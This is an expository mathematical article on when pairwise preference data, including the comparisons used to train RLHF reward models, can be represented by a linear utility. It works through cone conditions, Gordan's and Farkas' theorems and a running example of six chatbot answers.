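# When pairwise preferences can be represented by a linear utility: the cone condition and its equivalent forms

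## Comparisons, features and linear utilities

A pairwise preference is a record of which of two options someone preferred. Economists, decision analysts and the engineers who train AI systems collect these records, partly because people find it easier to compare options than to score them. In *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*, Ha and Haddawy (1999) give the example that most people can say which of two films they preferred but may struggle to describe their preferences over directors or costume designers.

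A utility assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for the options a person prefers. The simplest useful kind is linear, meaning that each option is described by a list of numerical features and its utility is a weighted sum of them, with the same weights for every option. Given finitely many comparisons and the features of every option in them, there may or may not be a set of weights that scores each preferred option above the rejected one. Such weights exist exactly when the differences in features between the preferred and rejected options satisfy a condition on a convex cone.

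### From a comparison to an inequality

Let each option x have d features, and write φ(x) for its feature vector, the list of those d numbers. Let w be a list of d weights. A linear utility is then u(x) = w·φ(x), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and summing. If someone preferred x to y, the utility has to satisfy w·φ(x) > w·φ(y), which is the same as

w·(φ(x) − φ(y)) > 0.

The vector z = φ(x) − φ(y) is the difference vector of the comparison. A data set of n comparisons yields difference vectors z1, …, zn, which form the rows of a matrix A. A separating vector is a vector w with w·zi > 0 for every i, and the data are consistent if a separating vector exists.

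Geometrically, w·z > 0 means that w and z make an angle of less than 90 degrees. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) picture each comparison as dividing the space of weight vectors in two along the plane at right angles to z, with the weights that agree with the comparison on one side. A linear utility agrees with all n comparisons exactly when the n half-spaces have a point in common.

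Comparisons depend on the options only through their difference vectors. If u(x) = w·φ(x) + b, the constant b appears on both sides of every comparison and cancels, so comparisons carry no information about the absolute level of utility. They don't fix its scale either, because if w separates the data, so does any positive multiple of w (a negative multiple reverses every comparison). A solution is therefore a direction, and choosing a single vector requires a convention for its length. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) makes the weights sum to one and also requires them to be nonnegative, which rules out some directions as well as fixing the scale.

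### Lotteries, attributes and reward models

Data of this form have long been studied in the theory of choice under risk. A lottery is a probability distribution over a fixed list of outcomes. If the features are the probabilities, the weights are the utilities of the outcomes and w·φ(x) is the lottery's expected utility, the central quantity in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory that drops the assumption that a person can compare any two alternatives. A finite list of recorded comparisons is similarly incomplete, since most pairs are missing.

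For two attributes, Ha and Haddawy use the multi-attribute utility k1u1 + k2u2 + k12u1u2, where u1 and u2 are known scores for the individual attributes and the three coefficients are unknown. The product term makes this utility non-linear in the scores, but it is linear in the coefficients, so the feature vector (u1, u2, u1u2) fits the set-up above. With n attributes there are 2ⁿ − 1 coefficients, and each comparison still gives one linear inequality in them, even when the options are uncertain prospects. Linearity therefore restricts how the weights enter, while the features can be any functions of the option, provided they are fixed in advance.

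The most recent source of such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. RLHF first trains a reward model, a network that scores answers. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used design in which a prompt and an answer pass through a Transformer network, and a single linear layer turns the network's internal state at the last token into one number, the reward. That internal state is φ(x) and the linear layer is w. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists the dimension of φ(x) for several older models: 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, and 12,288 for GPT-3. It also shows that fitting w under the Bradley–Terry model, which turns reward differences into choice probabilities, is a logistic regression on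 the difference vectors. The data identify w only in the directions that affect reward differences. For instance, if both answers in every recorded pair had the same length, the weight on length could be anything.

The linear description is exact only while the representation φ stays fixed. As Liu and colleagues note, engineers often train the rest of the network along with the last layer, so φ changes during training. The cone condition then applies to the network at a given moment and determines whether any last layer on the current features could reproduce the comparisons.

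The coordinates of such a representation are also unlabeled. To check what they encode, Huo and colleagues froze several reward models and trained a linear classifier on the internal state. For the model RM-Mistral-7B, the classifier separated helpful from unhelpful answers with 70.9% accuracy, on labels that split roughly 58 to 42, and succinct from verbose answers with 81.2%. An example with two features called helpfulness and brevity is therefore a drastic simplification, but reward models do partly encode these properties.

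### Why the inequality has to be strict

The weight vector w = 0 gives every option a utility of zero. It satisfies the weak inequality w·z ≥ 0 for every difference vector z, so a test that uses only weak inequalities would accept any data, even if the same person preferred x to y and later y to x. Requiring w ≠ 0 does not fix this. If the difference vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the nonzero vector w = (0, 1) satisfies both weak inequalities because it gives the two options in each pair equal utility.

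Ha and Haddawy define the admissible coefficients by weak inequalities and then describe contradictory statements as ones that leave no admissible coefficients. That description only works with strict inequalities, because the zero vector satisfies all the weak ones and so the admissible set is never empty. A similar problem arises in model fitting. A penalty that is zero unless the preferred option scores below the rejected one reaches its minimum at w = 0. Ge, Halpern and colleagues leave penalties of this type out of their analysis because the zero solution makes every ranking vacuous.

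For a finite data set, the strict system w·z > 0 has a solution exactly when the system w·z ≥ 1 does. If w is a separating vector, the smallest of the n values w·z is positive, and dividing w by it gives a vector with w·z ≥ 1 for every z.

A single preference between two options with identical features is enough to rule out every linear utility. The difference vector is zero, and w·0 = 0 for any weights w. Only adding a feature that distinguishes the two options can make a linear representation possible.

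### Six answers in three pairs

Suppose an annotator compares six chatbot answers, a to f, in three pairs. Each answer has a helpfulness score and a brevity score, in that order.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Difference vector |
|---|---|---|
| a = (3, 1) | b = (1, 2) | z1 = (2, −1) |
| c = (1, 4) | d = (2, 2) | z2 = (−1, 2) |
| e = (2, 3) | f = (3, 4) | z3 = (−1, −1) |

The annotator gave up one point of brevity for two of helpfulness when she chose a, and one point of helpfulness for two of brevity when she chose c. Her choice of e is odder, since e is both less helpful and longer than f. Perhaps she was responding to tone, which neither feature measures.

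A linear utility can represent any two of these comparisons. The weights (1, 1) give a value of 1 on both z1 and z2. The weights (0, −1), which ignore helpfulness and count brevity against an answer, give 1 on z1 and z3, and (−1, 0) gives 1 on z2 and z3. Each weight vector gives −2 on the comparison it leaves out. Because there are infinitely many directions, trying more vectors might never end, so we need a general criterion instead.

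Reproducing the recorded comparisons requires less than reproducing a complete ranking. If we use only z1 and z2 for now, the weights (4, 3) rank the six answers f, e, c, a, d, b from best to worst, while (3, 4) ranks them f, c, e, d, a, b. Both rankings agree with the two records. They differ on c against e and a against d, which nobody compared. Six answers form 15 pairs, and even the full table covers only three of them. Real data are incomplete in the same way. Ge, Halpern and colleagues assume complete rankings to keep their exposition simple, but acknowledge that typical RLHF data sets consist of pairwise comparisons.

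Linear utilities can also produce only a small share of the possible rankings. The six answers here can be ordered in 720 ways without ties, but linear utilities produce only 16 of these orderings. As w turns, the ordering changes only when w crosses a line perpendicular to the difference between two answers. The 15 pairs of answers share eight such lines, which cut the plane of weights into 16 sectors, one for each ordering. *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* (2018) divides the weights into regions in the same way, with one ranking for each region. For m options and d features, Ge, Halpern and colleagues bound the number of rankings above by m raised to a power proportional to d. This is far below the number of all orderings when d is small and m is large.

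A separating vector may leave ties among pairs that nobody compared. For example, the weights (1, 1) solve the "at least 1" system for z1 and z2 but give both a and d a score of 4. Ge, Halpern and colleagues state that any solution of this system is free of ties. That is true when the comparisons link all the options in a single chain, but it can fail for partial records, as this example shows. A small enough change in w breaks the tie and preserves every strict inequality, so consistent data always extend to at least one complete linear ranking, as long as no two options have the same features.

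### The cones

The remaining terms are geometric, and z1 and z2 are enough to illustrate most of them. They can be drawn as arrows from the origin, z1 to (2, −1) and z2 to (−1, 2).

The convex hull of a set of vectors is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that sum to one. For two vectors it is the line segment between their tips, and for three it is usually a filled triangle. For more vectors in the plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the tips.

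The preference cone C contains every combination p1z1 + … + pnzn with non-negative p's, which no longer have to sum to one. In the drawing, extending the segment between the tips inwards to the origin and outwards without limit gives a wedge with its corner at the origin. The wedge has an angle of about 143 degrees and covers the whole upper right quadrant. If w is positive on z1 and z2, it is also positive on everything in the wedge except the corner. For example, z1 + z2 = (1, 1) lies in C, so any w consistent with both comparisons also gives a higher utility to an answer that gains one point on each feature.

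The strict preference cone S is the set of combinations in which at least one p is positive. For z1 and z2, it is the same wedge without its corner. Dividing the p's by their sum turns any member of S into a point of the convex hull, so S consists of all positive multiples of points in the hull. C always equals S together with the zero vector, but S itself may or may not contain zero. If it does, the data are inconsistent. With only z1 and z2, S does not contain zero, but it would if the data also included a comparison with difference vector −z1, because z1 and −z1 add to zero. By the central theorem, S contains zero exactly when no separating vector exists.

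A cone is pointed if it never contains both a nonzero vector and its negative. A wedge that opens at less than 180 degrees is pointed, but a full line is not, and neither is a half-plane, because its edge is a full line through the origin.

The dual cone is the set of weight vectors w with w·z ≥ 0 for all z in C. Checking the original difference vectors is enough, because every other member of C is a non-negative combination of them. For z1 and z2 the conditions are 2w1 ≥ w2 and 2w2 ≥ w1. These define a wedge between the rays through (1, 2) and (2, 1), each perpendicular to one of the two difference vectors. The wedge has an angle of about 37 degrees. In the plane, the angles of a pointed wedge and its dual always add up to 180 degrees, so a wider preference cone leaves less room for the weights. The separating vectors are the points strictly inside the dual wedge; on its edges, one of the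 comparisons becomes a tie. Ha and Haddawy define the dual cone with ≤ 0 instead, which reflects it through the origin. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, uses ≥ 0 and identifies the dual cone with the set of all utilities that never give a preferred option the lower score.

The closure of a set adds every point that the set approaches without reaching. A preference cone built from finitely many vectors is already closed. Aryal derives this from the Minkowski–Weyl theorem, by which such a cone is also an intersection of finitely many half-spaces, each of which includes its boundary. A cone built from infinitely many vectors may not be closed. For example, the arrows (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 1) and so on tilt ever closer to the horizontal, and their cone is a wedge that includes its diagonal edge but not its horizontal one. The point (1, 0) is therefore in the closure but not in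 the cone. C and its closure satisfy the same weak linear inequalities, since the dual cone of the dual cone is the closure of C. The strict cone S may not be closed even when it is built from only two vectors, because it can omit zero. Points in S come arbitrarily close to zero, so the closure of S contains zero whether or not S does.

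## The consistency condition for strict preferences

In the example with six chatbot answers, a linear utility could represent any two of the three comparisons, but none of the weights tried fitted all three. The difference vectors were z1 = (2, −1), z2 = (−1, 2) and z3 = (−1, −1), and they add up to zero. So for any weights w,

w·z1 + w·z2 + w·z3 = w·(z1 + z2 + z3) = w·0 = 0.

Three positive numbers cannot add up to zero, so any choice of weights ties or reverses at least one comparison. Therefore, no linear utility fits the annotator's choices.

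The same argument works when the comparisons enter the sum with unequal weights. A conflict certificate is a list of non-negative numbers p1, …, pn, not all zero, with p1z1 + … + pnzn = 0. If w were a separating vector, we could multiply each inequality w·zi > 0 by pi and add the results. The sum p1(w·z1) + … + pn(w·zn) would be positive, because no term is negative and at least one is positive. But this sum equals w·0 = 0, so no separating vector exists when there is a conflict certificate.

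Every inconsistent data set also has a conflict certificate, though this is less obvious. It follows from Gordan's theorem, which states that either a separating vector or a conflict certificate exists, but never both. Gordan's theorem is a theorem of the alternative, a theorem that exactly one of two linear systems has a solution. Border (2020), in *Inequalities and alternatives*, dates it to 1873, the year Paul Gordan published *Ueber die Auflösung linearer Gleichungen mit reellen Coefficienten* ("On the solution of linear equations with real coefficients"). Farkas, Stiemke, Ville and Motzkin later proved alternatives for other combinations of equations and inequalities.

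Both answers come with evidence that anyone can check by hand. One can verify a separating vector by computing n dot products and seeing that they are all positive, and a certificate by adding up d columns of numbers and seeing that each total is zero.

### Six equivalent conditions

For a finite list of one or more difference vectors, the following conditions are equivalent:

1. A separating vector exists: some w has w·z > 0 for every difference vector z.
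2. Some w has w·z ≥ 1 for every difference vector z.
3. No conflict certificate exists.
4. Zero lies outside the convex hull of the difference vectors.
5. No difference vector is zero, and the preference cone C is pointed.
6. No difference vector is zero, and the dual cone has an interior, meaning that it contains a small ball around at least one of its points.

Conditions (1) and (3) are equivalent by Gordan's theorem. Condition (3) means that the strict preference cone S does not contain zero.

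### The nearest point of the hull

The step from (4) to (1) is the hard part of the proof because it must produce a separating vector from the mere absence of a conflict. Suppose that zero lies outside the convex hull, and write |v| for the length of a vector v. The hull of finitely many vectors is closed and bounded, so it contains a point h at the smallest distance from zero. (The nearest point is also unique, by a general result on closed convex sets in the University of Pennsylvania's *The Separating Hyperplane Theorem*, but the proof only needs one to exist.) Since zero is not in the hull, h is not zero. We claim that h is a separating vector.

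Take any difference vector z. Both h and z lie in the hull, so the whole segment between them does too. Its points are h + t(z − h) for t between 0 and 1, and none of them is closer to zero than h. Therefore

|h|² ≤ |h + t(z − h)|² = |h|² + 2t h·(z − h) + t²|z − h|².

Subtracting |h|² and dividing by 2t, for t > 0, leaves

0 ≤ h·(z − h) + (t/2)|z − h|².

This holds for every positive t up to 1, and the last term tends to 0 as t does, so h·(z − h) ≥ 0. Therefore h·z ≥ |h|² > 0. Since z was an arbitrary difference vector, w = h separates the data.

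Geometrically, if h·z were less than |h|², moving slightly from h towards z would give a point closer to zero, so h would not be the nearest point.

For z1 and z2 alone, the hull is the segment from (2, −1) to (−1, 2). Its nearest point to zero is the midpoint, h = (½, ½), and h·z1 = h·z2 = ½ = |h|². This h has the same direction as the weights (1, 1) found earlier by trial. Adding z3 makes the hull a triangle with zero at its center, so the nearest point is zero itself and the construction gives no usable weights.

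Sherstov's *Separating hyperplane theorem* uses the same idea to separate two disjoint convex sets, starting with a pair of closest points, one in each set. Grinberg (2017), in *Elementary derivations of some results of linear optimization*, also derives Gordan's theorem from the alternative that either zero lies in the hull or a linear function separates it from the hull, but he proves that alternative without limits or nearest points. His proof is longer, but it works in any ordered number system, including the rational numbers. So if all the features are rational, consistent data have a rational separating vector, and inconsistent data have a rational certificate that can be multiplied by a common denominator to give whole numbers.

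### The remaining links

**(1) and (2).** A vector that satisfies (2) also satisfies (1). Conversely, dividing a separating vector by its smallest value of w·z gives (2), as before. This rescaling requires that the length of w be unrestricted. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) restricts every weight to the range from −1 to 1, so a fixed threshold can fail on consistent data. The values of w·z1 and w·z2 add up to w1 + w2, which is then at most 2, so the smaller value is at most 1. Requiring both values to be at least 2 would reject z1 and z2, although they are consistent.

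The weighted sum at the start of the section shows that a separating vector rules out a certificate, so (1) implies (3). To show that (3) implies (4), suppose that zero lies in the hull. Then it is a weighted average of the difference vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to one. These weights are not all zero, so they form a certificate, which contradicts (3). The nearest-point argument shows that (4) implies (1), so the three conditions are equivalent.

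**(3) and (5).** Suppose first that (5) fails. If some difference vector is zero, putting weight 1 on it and 0 on the others gives a certificate. If the cone is not pointed, it contains both v and −v for some nonzero vector v. Write v = a1z1 + … + anzn and −v = b1z1 + … + bnzn with non-negative coefficients. The sums a1 + b1, …, an + bn then form a certificate, and they are not all zero because v isn't zero.

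Now suppose that a certificate p exists and that no difference vector is zero. Some weight is positive, say p1. Dividing the equation p1z1 + … + pnzn = 0 by p1 and moving z1 to the other side expresses −z1 as a non-negative combination of the remaining difference vectors. The cone therefore contains both z1 and −z1, so it is not pointed.

**(1) and (6).** Let w be a separating vector. No difference vector is zero, since w·0 = 0. Let s be the smallest value of w·z over the difference vectors z, and let L be the length of the longest one. Adding a vector v to w changes each w·z by at most |v|L, so (w + v)·z is non-negative for every z whenever |v| ≤ s/L. The dual cone therefore contains a ball of radius s/L around w.

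Conversely, suppose that the dual cone contains a ball of radius r around w and that z is a nonzero difference vector. The point w − rz/|z| lies on the surface of the ball, so it belongs to the dual cone, and its dot product with z, which is w·z − r|z|, is non-negative. Therefore w·z ≥ r|z| > 0. The argument also shows that if no difference vector is zero, the separating vectors are exactly the interior points of the dual cone.

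### Why (5) and (6) exclude zero vectors

Conditions (5) and (6) are wrong without the clause about zero vectors. For example, if we add to z1 and z2 a strict preference between two answers with identical scores, its difference vector is (0, 0), which makes the data inconsistent.

The preference cone does not change, though, because adding multiples of zero to a combination has no effect. It is still the wedge of about 143 degrees, which is pointed, and the dual cone is still the wedge of about 37 degrees, which has an interior. If the zero vector is the only record, the preference cone is the single point zero, which is pointed because it contains no nonzero vector, and the dual cone is the whole plane.

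Conditions (3) and (4) need no extra clause to exclude zero vectors, because a zero vector gives a certificate on its own and puts zero in the convex hull. Border lists the two ways a certificate can arise: some row of the matrix A is zero, or the cone contains a nonzero point and its negative. His verbal summary, that the rows lie in an open half-space if the cone is pointed, needs the assumption that no row is zero.

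### Equal averages

A certificate has a plain meaning in terms of the options. Suppose the i-th record is a preference for xi over yi. Then zi = φ(xi) − φ(yi), and the certificate equation rearranges to

p1φ(x1) + … + pnφ(xn) = p1φ(y1) + … + pnφ(yn).

Dividing both sides by p1 + … + pn turns each into a weighted average, so the chosen options and the rejected options have the same weighted average features. A linear utility is a weighted sum of features, so its average over each group depends only on that group's average features and must be the same for both. But if each chosen option had a higher utility than the one it beat, the chosen group would have a higher average utility. Therefore, no linear utility can represent these preferences.

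In the running example, the weights are all equal. The chosen answers a, c and e have the same average helpfulness (2) and average brevity (8/3) as the rejected answers b, d and f, so no linear utility over helpfulness and brevity can represent all three of the annotator's choices.

When the certificate consists of whole numbers, totals can replace averages. The conflict is then a list of recorded comparisons, possibly with repeats, in which the chosen and the rejected options have the same total for every feature. In this example, both groups have a total helpfulness of 6 and a total brevity of 8.

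The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Motzkin transposition theorem* describes Gordan's theorem in a space with one dimension for each comparison instead of one for each feature. As w ranges over all possible weights, the points (w·z1, …, w·zn) form a subspace. The data are consistent if this subspace contains a point whose coordinates are all positive. Otherwise, some nonzero vector with no negative coordinates is perpendicular to the subspace, and that vector is a certificate. For the three comparisons, the subspace is the plane of all triples that add up to zero. No triple in this plane has all positive coordinates, and (1, 1, 1) is perpendicular to it.

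The annotator's preferences are not contradictory in the ordinary sense. The three records compare six different answers, so no chain of preferences leads back to its start. The pairs do not overlap, so each record halves the number of possible rankings, and 90 of the 720 rankings of the six answers agree with all three records. None of these 90 is among the 16 rankings that a linear utility can produce.

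Any weights that fit the first two comparisons must, as noted earlier, give higher utility to an answer that gains one point on each feature. Answer f scores exactly one point higher than e on each feature, but the annotator chose e, so no linear utility fits all three comparisons. Only the features connect e and f to the other four answers, since no recorded preference does.

Adding a feature may therefore remove the conflict. Any certificate for the enlarged data must also be a certificate for the original two features, and those all give the three comparisons equal weight. So the conflict remains only if the three differences in the new feature also add up to zero. Suppose the annotator also scored tone, and e scored one point higher than f while the other two pairs were tied. The difference vectors become (2, −1, 0), (−1, 2, 0) and (−1, −1, 1), and the feature weights (1, 1, 3) give each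 vector a value of 1. If tone were instead equal within every pair, the conflict would remain.

### When every conflict is a cycle

A preference cycle, such as x over y, y over z and z over x, is a conflict for any choice of features. The difference vectors φ(x) − φ(y), φ(y) − φ(z) and φ(z) − φ(x) add up to zero because each feature vector is added once and subtracted once. Aryal uses the economists' term "money pump" for a sequence of strict improvements that returns to its starting point.

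The converse holds if the features put no restriction on the utility. Suppose each of m options has its own indicator feature, which is 1 for that option and 0 for the others. The weight on each indicator is then that option's utility, so the utilities can take any values. With these features, (1) reduces to whether some utility function agrees with the comparisons, and one does whenever the comparisons contain no cycles.

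We can see why by drawing each option as a dot and each recorded preference as an arrow from the preferred option to the rejected one. If the numbers p1, …, pn are amounts of flow along the arrows, then the entry of p1z1 + … + pnzn for a given option is the flow out of it minus the flow into it. A certificate is therefore a flow that balances at every option.

Any such flow is a sum of cycles. A walk that starts along an arrow with positive flow can always continue along another, because flow into an option must be balanced by flow out of it. There are finitely many options, so the walk eventually revisits one and closes a loop. Subtracting the smallest flow on any arrow of the loop from all the loop's arrows empties at least one of them and leaves the remaining flow balanced. Repeating this empties all the arrows after at most n rounds. Each round removes one cycle of recorded preferences,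 so a certificate can exist only if the data contain a cycle.

Aryal uses the same decomposition to prove a related result about the cone. With indicator features, which give each option its own basis vector, the difference between y and x is a sum of recorded improvements exactly when a chain of recorded preferences leads from x up to y. The proof splits a flow between the two options into a path and some cycles. So with these features, a comparison between two options follows from the data only if transitivity implies it.

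With fewer features than this, a linear utility requires more than transitivity. The smallest example has one feature and three options, which Nasipuri and colleagues place at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. A positive weight ranks them in one direction and a negative weight in the other, so no linear utility can produce the other four of the six rankings, including both that put the middle option first. Someone who prefers a medium-length answer to a short one and to a long one has difference vectors 1 and −1 on the feature of length. These sum to zero, so no linear utility represents the preferences, even though they contain no cycle.

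### Feature-balanced flows

The picture of flow along arrows also works with arbitrary features. Nasipuri and colleagues define the net flow at an option a, written ν(a), as the total flow out of a minus the total flow into it. Collecting the terms of the certificate equation by option instead of by comparison gives

p1z1 + … + pnzn = sum over all options a of ν(a)φ(a).

They call a nonzero flow feature-balanced if this sum is zero. By Gordan's theorem, a linear reward can represent the comparisons exactly when no feature-balanced flow exists. (The formula in their proposition omits the requirement that the flow be nonzero, which the wording beside it includes. Without it the zero flow would always qualify.)

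The regrouping separates cycles from conflicts that depend on the features. If the net flow is zero at every option, the sum is zero for any features, and the flow consists of cycles. Otherwise, some options have positive net flow and others negative, and the contributions cancel only for particular features. In the running example, the arrows from a to b, from c to d and from e to f each carry one unit, so the net flow is +1 at the three chosen answers and −1 at the three rejected ones.

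Nasipuri and colleagues work with comparisons pooled from several people and delete some until no cycle remains. The rest of their argument shows how many options a conflict must then involve, and it also applies to a single person's records if they contain no cycle.

First, the net flow ν(a) is nonzero for some options. Without cycles, the options can be ordered to agree with every comparison. If r(a) is the position of option a in this order, the preferred option's position exceeds the rejected one's by at least 1 in each comparison. The sum of ν(a)r(a) over all options equals the sum, over all comparisons, of the flow times the difference in position. This is at least the total flow, which is positive, so ν cannot be zero everywhere.

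Second, the numbers ν(a) add up to zero, because each unit of flow leaves one option and enters another. If the flow is feature-balanced, the vectors ν(a)φ(a) also add up to zero. A set of points is affinely dependent if it admits such coefficients, not all zero, as do three points on a line or any four points in a plane. Points in d dimensions are in general position if no d + 1 or fewer of them are affinely dependent. (The definition printed by Nasipuri and colleagues mistakenly describes dependence instead of independence, but their proof uses the correct notion.) If the points φ(a) are in general position, a conflict without a cycle must therefore involve at least d + 2 options with nonzero net flow.

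The running example has conflicts of exactly this minimum size. Answer d = (2, 2) lies inside the triangle formed by a = (3, 1), b = (1, 2) and f = (3, 4), and no three of these four answers are on a line. Imagine an annotator who preferred d to each of the other three. Weights of 2 on d over a, 3 on d over b and 1 on d over f give

2(−1, 1) + 3(1, 0) + (−1, −2) = (0, 0).

So the three preferences conflict. This example has d + 2 = 4 options with d = 2 features. Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, observes more generally that no linear weighting can rank a point inside a triangle above or below all three corners. An option surrounded by more extreme ones can therefore never have the highest linear utility.

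Cover also shows how to represent such a taste by adding a feature. Suppose a person ranks options by how close their features are to an ideal point q. Half the squared distance from φ(x) to q is ½|φ(x)|² − q·φ(x) + ½|q|². The last term is the same for every option, so the ranking is linear once ½|φ(x)|² is added as a feature. If the ideal point is (2, 2), the weights (2, 2, −1) on helpfulness, brevity and the new feature give d a utility of 4, b 3.5, a 3 and f 1.5. Nasipuri and colleagues mention richer features as one remedy for rankings that a linear reward cannot produce, but they instead add a separate correction to each option's reward.

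### How many options are always safe

Nasipuri and colleagues infer that, because a conflict without a cycle needs at least d + 2 options, a linear reward can represent every acyclic set of comparisons among at most d + 1 options in general position. Consistent with this, two of their fitting methods left no violations in a simulation with six options and five features.

The result follows as well from Cover's paper, which counts the rankings that a linear utility can produce. An art judge who scores n paintings on d attributes and ranks them by a weighted average can produce any of the n! rankings if d is at least n − 1 and the paintings are in general position. A set of comparisons without a cycle always extends to a complete ranking, so some weights reproduce it. Below that threshold the number falls quickly. Writing Q(n, d) for the number of rankings, Cover derives the recurrence

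Q(n + 1, d) = Q(n, d) + nQ(n, d − 1).

A new option adds n planes to the space of weights, and each plane splits Q(n, d − 1) of the existing regions in two. With four options, linear weights can produce all 24 rankings if there are three features, but only 12 if there are two. With ten options and two features, the recurrence gives 90 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings. Cover's definition of general position is slightly too weak for the exact count because it allows parallel differences. For example, the corners of a square satisfy it, but linear weights can order them in only eight ways. This does not affect the case of at most d + 1 options.

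The corollary depends on general position. With two features, b = (1, 2), e = (2, 3) and f = (3, 4) are d + 1 = 3 answers, but they lie on a line, with e halfway between b and f. Preferring e to both b and f is a conflict, because the differences e − b = (1, 1) and e − f = (−1, −1) sum to zero.

For a reward model with 4,096 features, such as one built on LLaMA 7B, the limit is 4,097 answers. Data sets for training reward models can be much larger, and Nasipuri and colleagues expect the number of options to far exceed the number of features. Sparse comparisons can still be guaranteed a linear utility well beyond that limit. If the difference vectors are linearly independent, their weighted sum is zero only when all the weights are zero, so there is no certificate. Up to d comparisons can meet this condition, and they cover as many as 2d options if no two share one. This is why any two of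 the three original comparisons had a linear utility, although each pair involves four answers described by two features.

Each limit is sufficient for consistency but not necessary. If someone's choices follow fixed weights on the recorded features, the data will be consistent regardless of the number of comparisons or options.

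## Weak preferences, indifference and positive feature weights

So far every record has been a strict preference. An annotator may also report that two answers are equally good, or we may know only that the chosen option was at least as good as the rejected one. Economists usually read choices in this weaker way. In *Revealed Convex Preference*, Quah and Tang (2026) infer only that a consumer weakly prefers the bundle of goods she picks to everything else she could afford. They derive strict preferences from a separate assumption that more of any good is better. They test whether such data fit convex preferences, a broader class than linear ones, but the same mix of weak and strict preferences arises for linear utilities.

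A weak preference for x over y requires w·z ≥ 0, and an indifference requires w·z = 0. These constraints never conflict with one another, because w = 0 satisfies them all, but they can rule out a strict preference. To see when they do, we need to know which inequalities follow from a list of weak ones.

### Farkas' lemma

Let z1, …, zn be the difference vectors of n weak preferences, and let v be any vector with d entries. Farkas' lemma states that exactly one of the following holds:

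1. The vector v lies in the preference cone C, so v = p1z1 + … + pnzn for some non-negative numbers p1, …, pn.
2. Some weight vector w has w·zi ≥ 0 for every i, but w·v < 0.

The two cannot hold together, because (1) would make w·v a sum of non-negative terms. By the lemma, w·v ≥ 0 follows from the recorded inequalities only if it is a non-negative combination of them. Biggs (2020), in *Linear Programming from Fibonacci to Farkas*, presents the lemma in this form. Gyula Farkas was a professor of theoretical physics who needed the lemma for mechanics, where a body resting against an obstacle can move away from it but not into it. The standard reference is his 1902 paper *Theorie der einfachen Ungleichungen* ("Theory of simple inequalities"). Prekopa (1978), in *On the Development of Optimization Theory*, points out a gap in the first proof Farkas published, in the 1890s, but the 1902 paper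 contains a correct proof.

The proof that (2) holds whenever (1) fails relies on C being closed. This follows from the Minkowski–Weyl theorem, but we can also prove it directly. Any point of C is a combination of difference vectors with positive coefficients. If those vectors are linearly dependent, some combination of them with at least one positive coefficient equals zero. Subtracting a multiple of this combination doesn't change the point, and we can choose the multiple so that one of the original coefficients becomes zero while the others stay non-negative. Repeating this step leaves only linearly independent vectors. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) credits this reduction to Carathéodory.

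So C is a union of finitely many smaller cones, one for each linearly independent set of difference vectors. Each smaller cone is closed, because if a sequence of its points converges, the coefficients also converge, and limits of non-negative numbers are non-negative. A finite union of closed sets is closed, so C is closed.

Now suppose that v lies outside C. Since C is closed, it contains a point h at the smallest distance from v. Let w = h − v, which is not zero. For any z in C and any t > 0, the point h + tz is in C and so is no closer to v than h. The calculation used for the nearest point of the convex hull then gives w·z ≥ 0. The point (1 + t)h is also in C for small t of either sign, so w·h = 0. Therefore w·v = w·(h − w) = −|w|² < 0, which completes the proof. Border argues in the same way, but uses a general theorem to separate v from C.

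For example, suppose the annotator weakly prefers a to b and c to d, giving the weak records z1 = (2, −1) and z2 = (−1, 2). To test whether she must also weakly prefer an answer that gains a point of helpfulness and loses a point of brevity, let v = (1, −1). The nearest point of C is h = (1.2, −0.6), on the ray through z1. This gives w = (0.2, 0.4), which has the same direction as (1, 2). The weights (1, 2) give z1 a value of 0, z2 a value of 3 and v a value of −1, so this preference does not follow from the two records.

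### From Farkas to Gordan

Gordan's theorem concerns strict inequalities, which do not appear in Farkas' lemma. The rescaling from the previous sections connects the two, because strict preference data are consistent exactly when some w satisfies w·zi ≥ 1 for every i.

Let **1** be the vector of n ones, and let s be the vector of surpluses w·zi − 1. The condition becomes **1** = Aw − s with s ≥ 0. The product Aw is a combination of the columns of A, each of which contains the n differences in one feature. The data are therefore consistent exactly when **1** lies in the cone generated by the columns of A, their negatives, and the n vectors that have −1 in one position and 0 elsewhere. The negatives are included because the weights can have either sign.

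If **1** lies outside this cone, Farkas' lemma gives a vector q with q·**1** < 0 whose dot product with every generator is non-negative. Each column appears among the generators with both signs, so its dot product with q is zero. The remaining generators imply that no entry of q is positive. The vector p = −q therefore has no negative entry, has a positive total and satisfies p1z1 + … + pnzn = 0, so it is a conflict certificate. Border leaves this derivation as an exercise and gives the rescaling as a hint.

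### Strict, weak and indifferent records together

Motzkin's theorem covers data that mix all three kinds of record and include at least one strict preference. Either some w satisfies every record, or some weights p1, …, pn give p1z1 + … + pnzn = 0 under these rules:

- weights on strict and weak preferences are non-negative;
- weights on indifferences can have either sign;
- at least one strict preference has a positive weight.

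Such weights form a conflict certificate for mixed data. They rule out every w because the weighted sum of the values w·z would again have to be both positive and zero.

The theorem can also be stated in terms of the preference cone C. An indifference amounts to two opposite weak preferences, so it contributes both z and −z to C. The data are consistent exactly when C does not contain the negative of any strict difference vector. This follows from solving the certificate equation for one of the strict difference vectors, as in the earlier argument about pointed cones.

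To prove the harder direction, suppose that C does not contain the negative of any strict difference vector. For each strict record zi, Farkas' lemma with v = −zi gives a weight vector wi that is non-negative on all of C and positive on zi. The sum of these weight vectors is positive on each strict record, because one term is positive there and the others are non-negative. The sum is also non-negative on weak records, and it is zero on an indifference z because it is non-negative on both z and −z.

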